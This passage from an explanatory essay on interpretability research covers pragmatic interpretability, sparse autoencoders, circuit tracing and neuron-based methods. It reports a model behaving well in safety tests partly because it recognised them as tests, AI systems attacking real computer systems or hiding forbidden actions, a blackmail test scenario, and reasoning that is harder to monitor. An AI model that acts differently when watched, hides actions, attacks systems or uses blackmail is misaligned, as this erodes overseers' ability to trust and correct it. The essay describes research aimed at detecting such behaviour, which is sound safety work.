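Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved in safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. The method was crude and didn't require understanding the circuit.

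The team's experience with SAEs was another reason. For much of 2024, the team had tried to improve SAEs' scores for reconstruction and interpretability, and Nanda felt that it learned little. It learned more by using SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

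This is an argument against making full explanation the goal, but it leaves a role for circuit tracing. Attribution graphs have been most useful for suggesting unexpected explanations, such as that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance. Nanda still supports curiosity-driven research, but recommends checking after about two weeks whether it has produced something that an objective task can confirm.

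Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

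One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to monitor what happens inside a model. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

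Circuit tracing is meant to answer such questions, but current graphs work best on short prompts, and these incidents can involve long sequences of actions. Lindsey's update presents complete decomposition as the team's historical focus, but the team kept publishing on circuits during 2026, including studies of attention heads and interference weights.

### The case for continuing

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argued for basic research by comparing AI models to living organisms. Nobody designs the mechanisms of either directly, so studying models is closer to biology than to engineering. If the comparison holds, it is hard to predict which discoveries will be useful. Lindsey and Nanda have since helped lead their teams towards more immediate problems, while McGrath co-wrote the Goodfire paper on neurons.

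Neurons could make it easier to combine basic and practical work, because they require no training beyond the model's own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training.

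Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead, and studying neurons helped show how. Understanding the mechanism changed the safety conclusion, because a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may still contain that knowledge.

Circuit tracing has also produced at least one practical result that a list of active features would probably not have shown. In the blackmail test described earlier, researchers used features' connections to identify the one desperation feature that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to act. This is a single case in an artificial scenario, but it is the kind of objective task that Nanda asks researchers to use.
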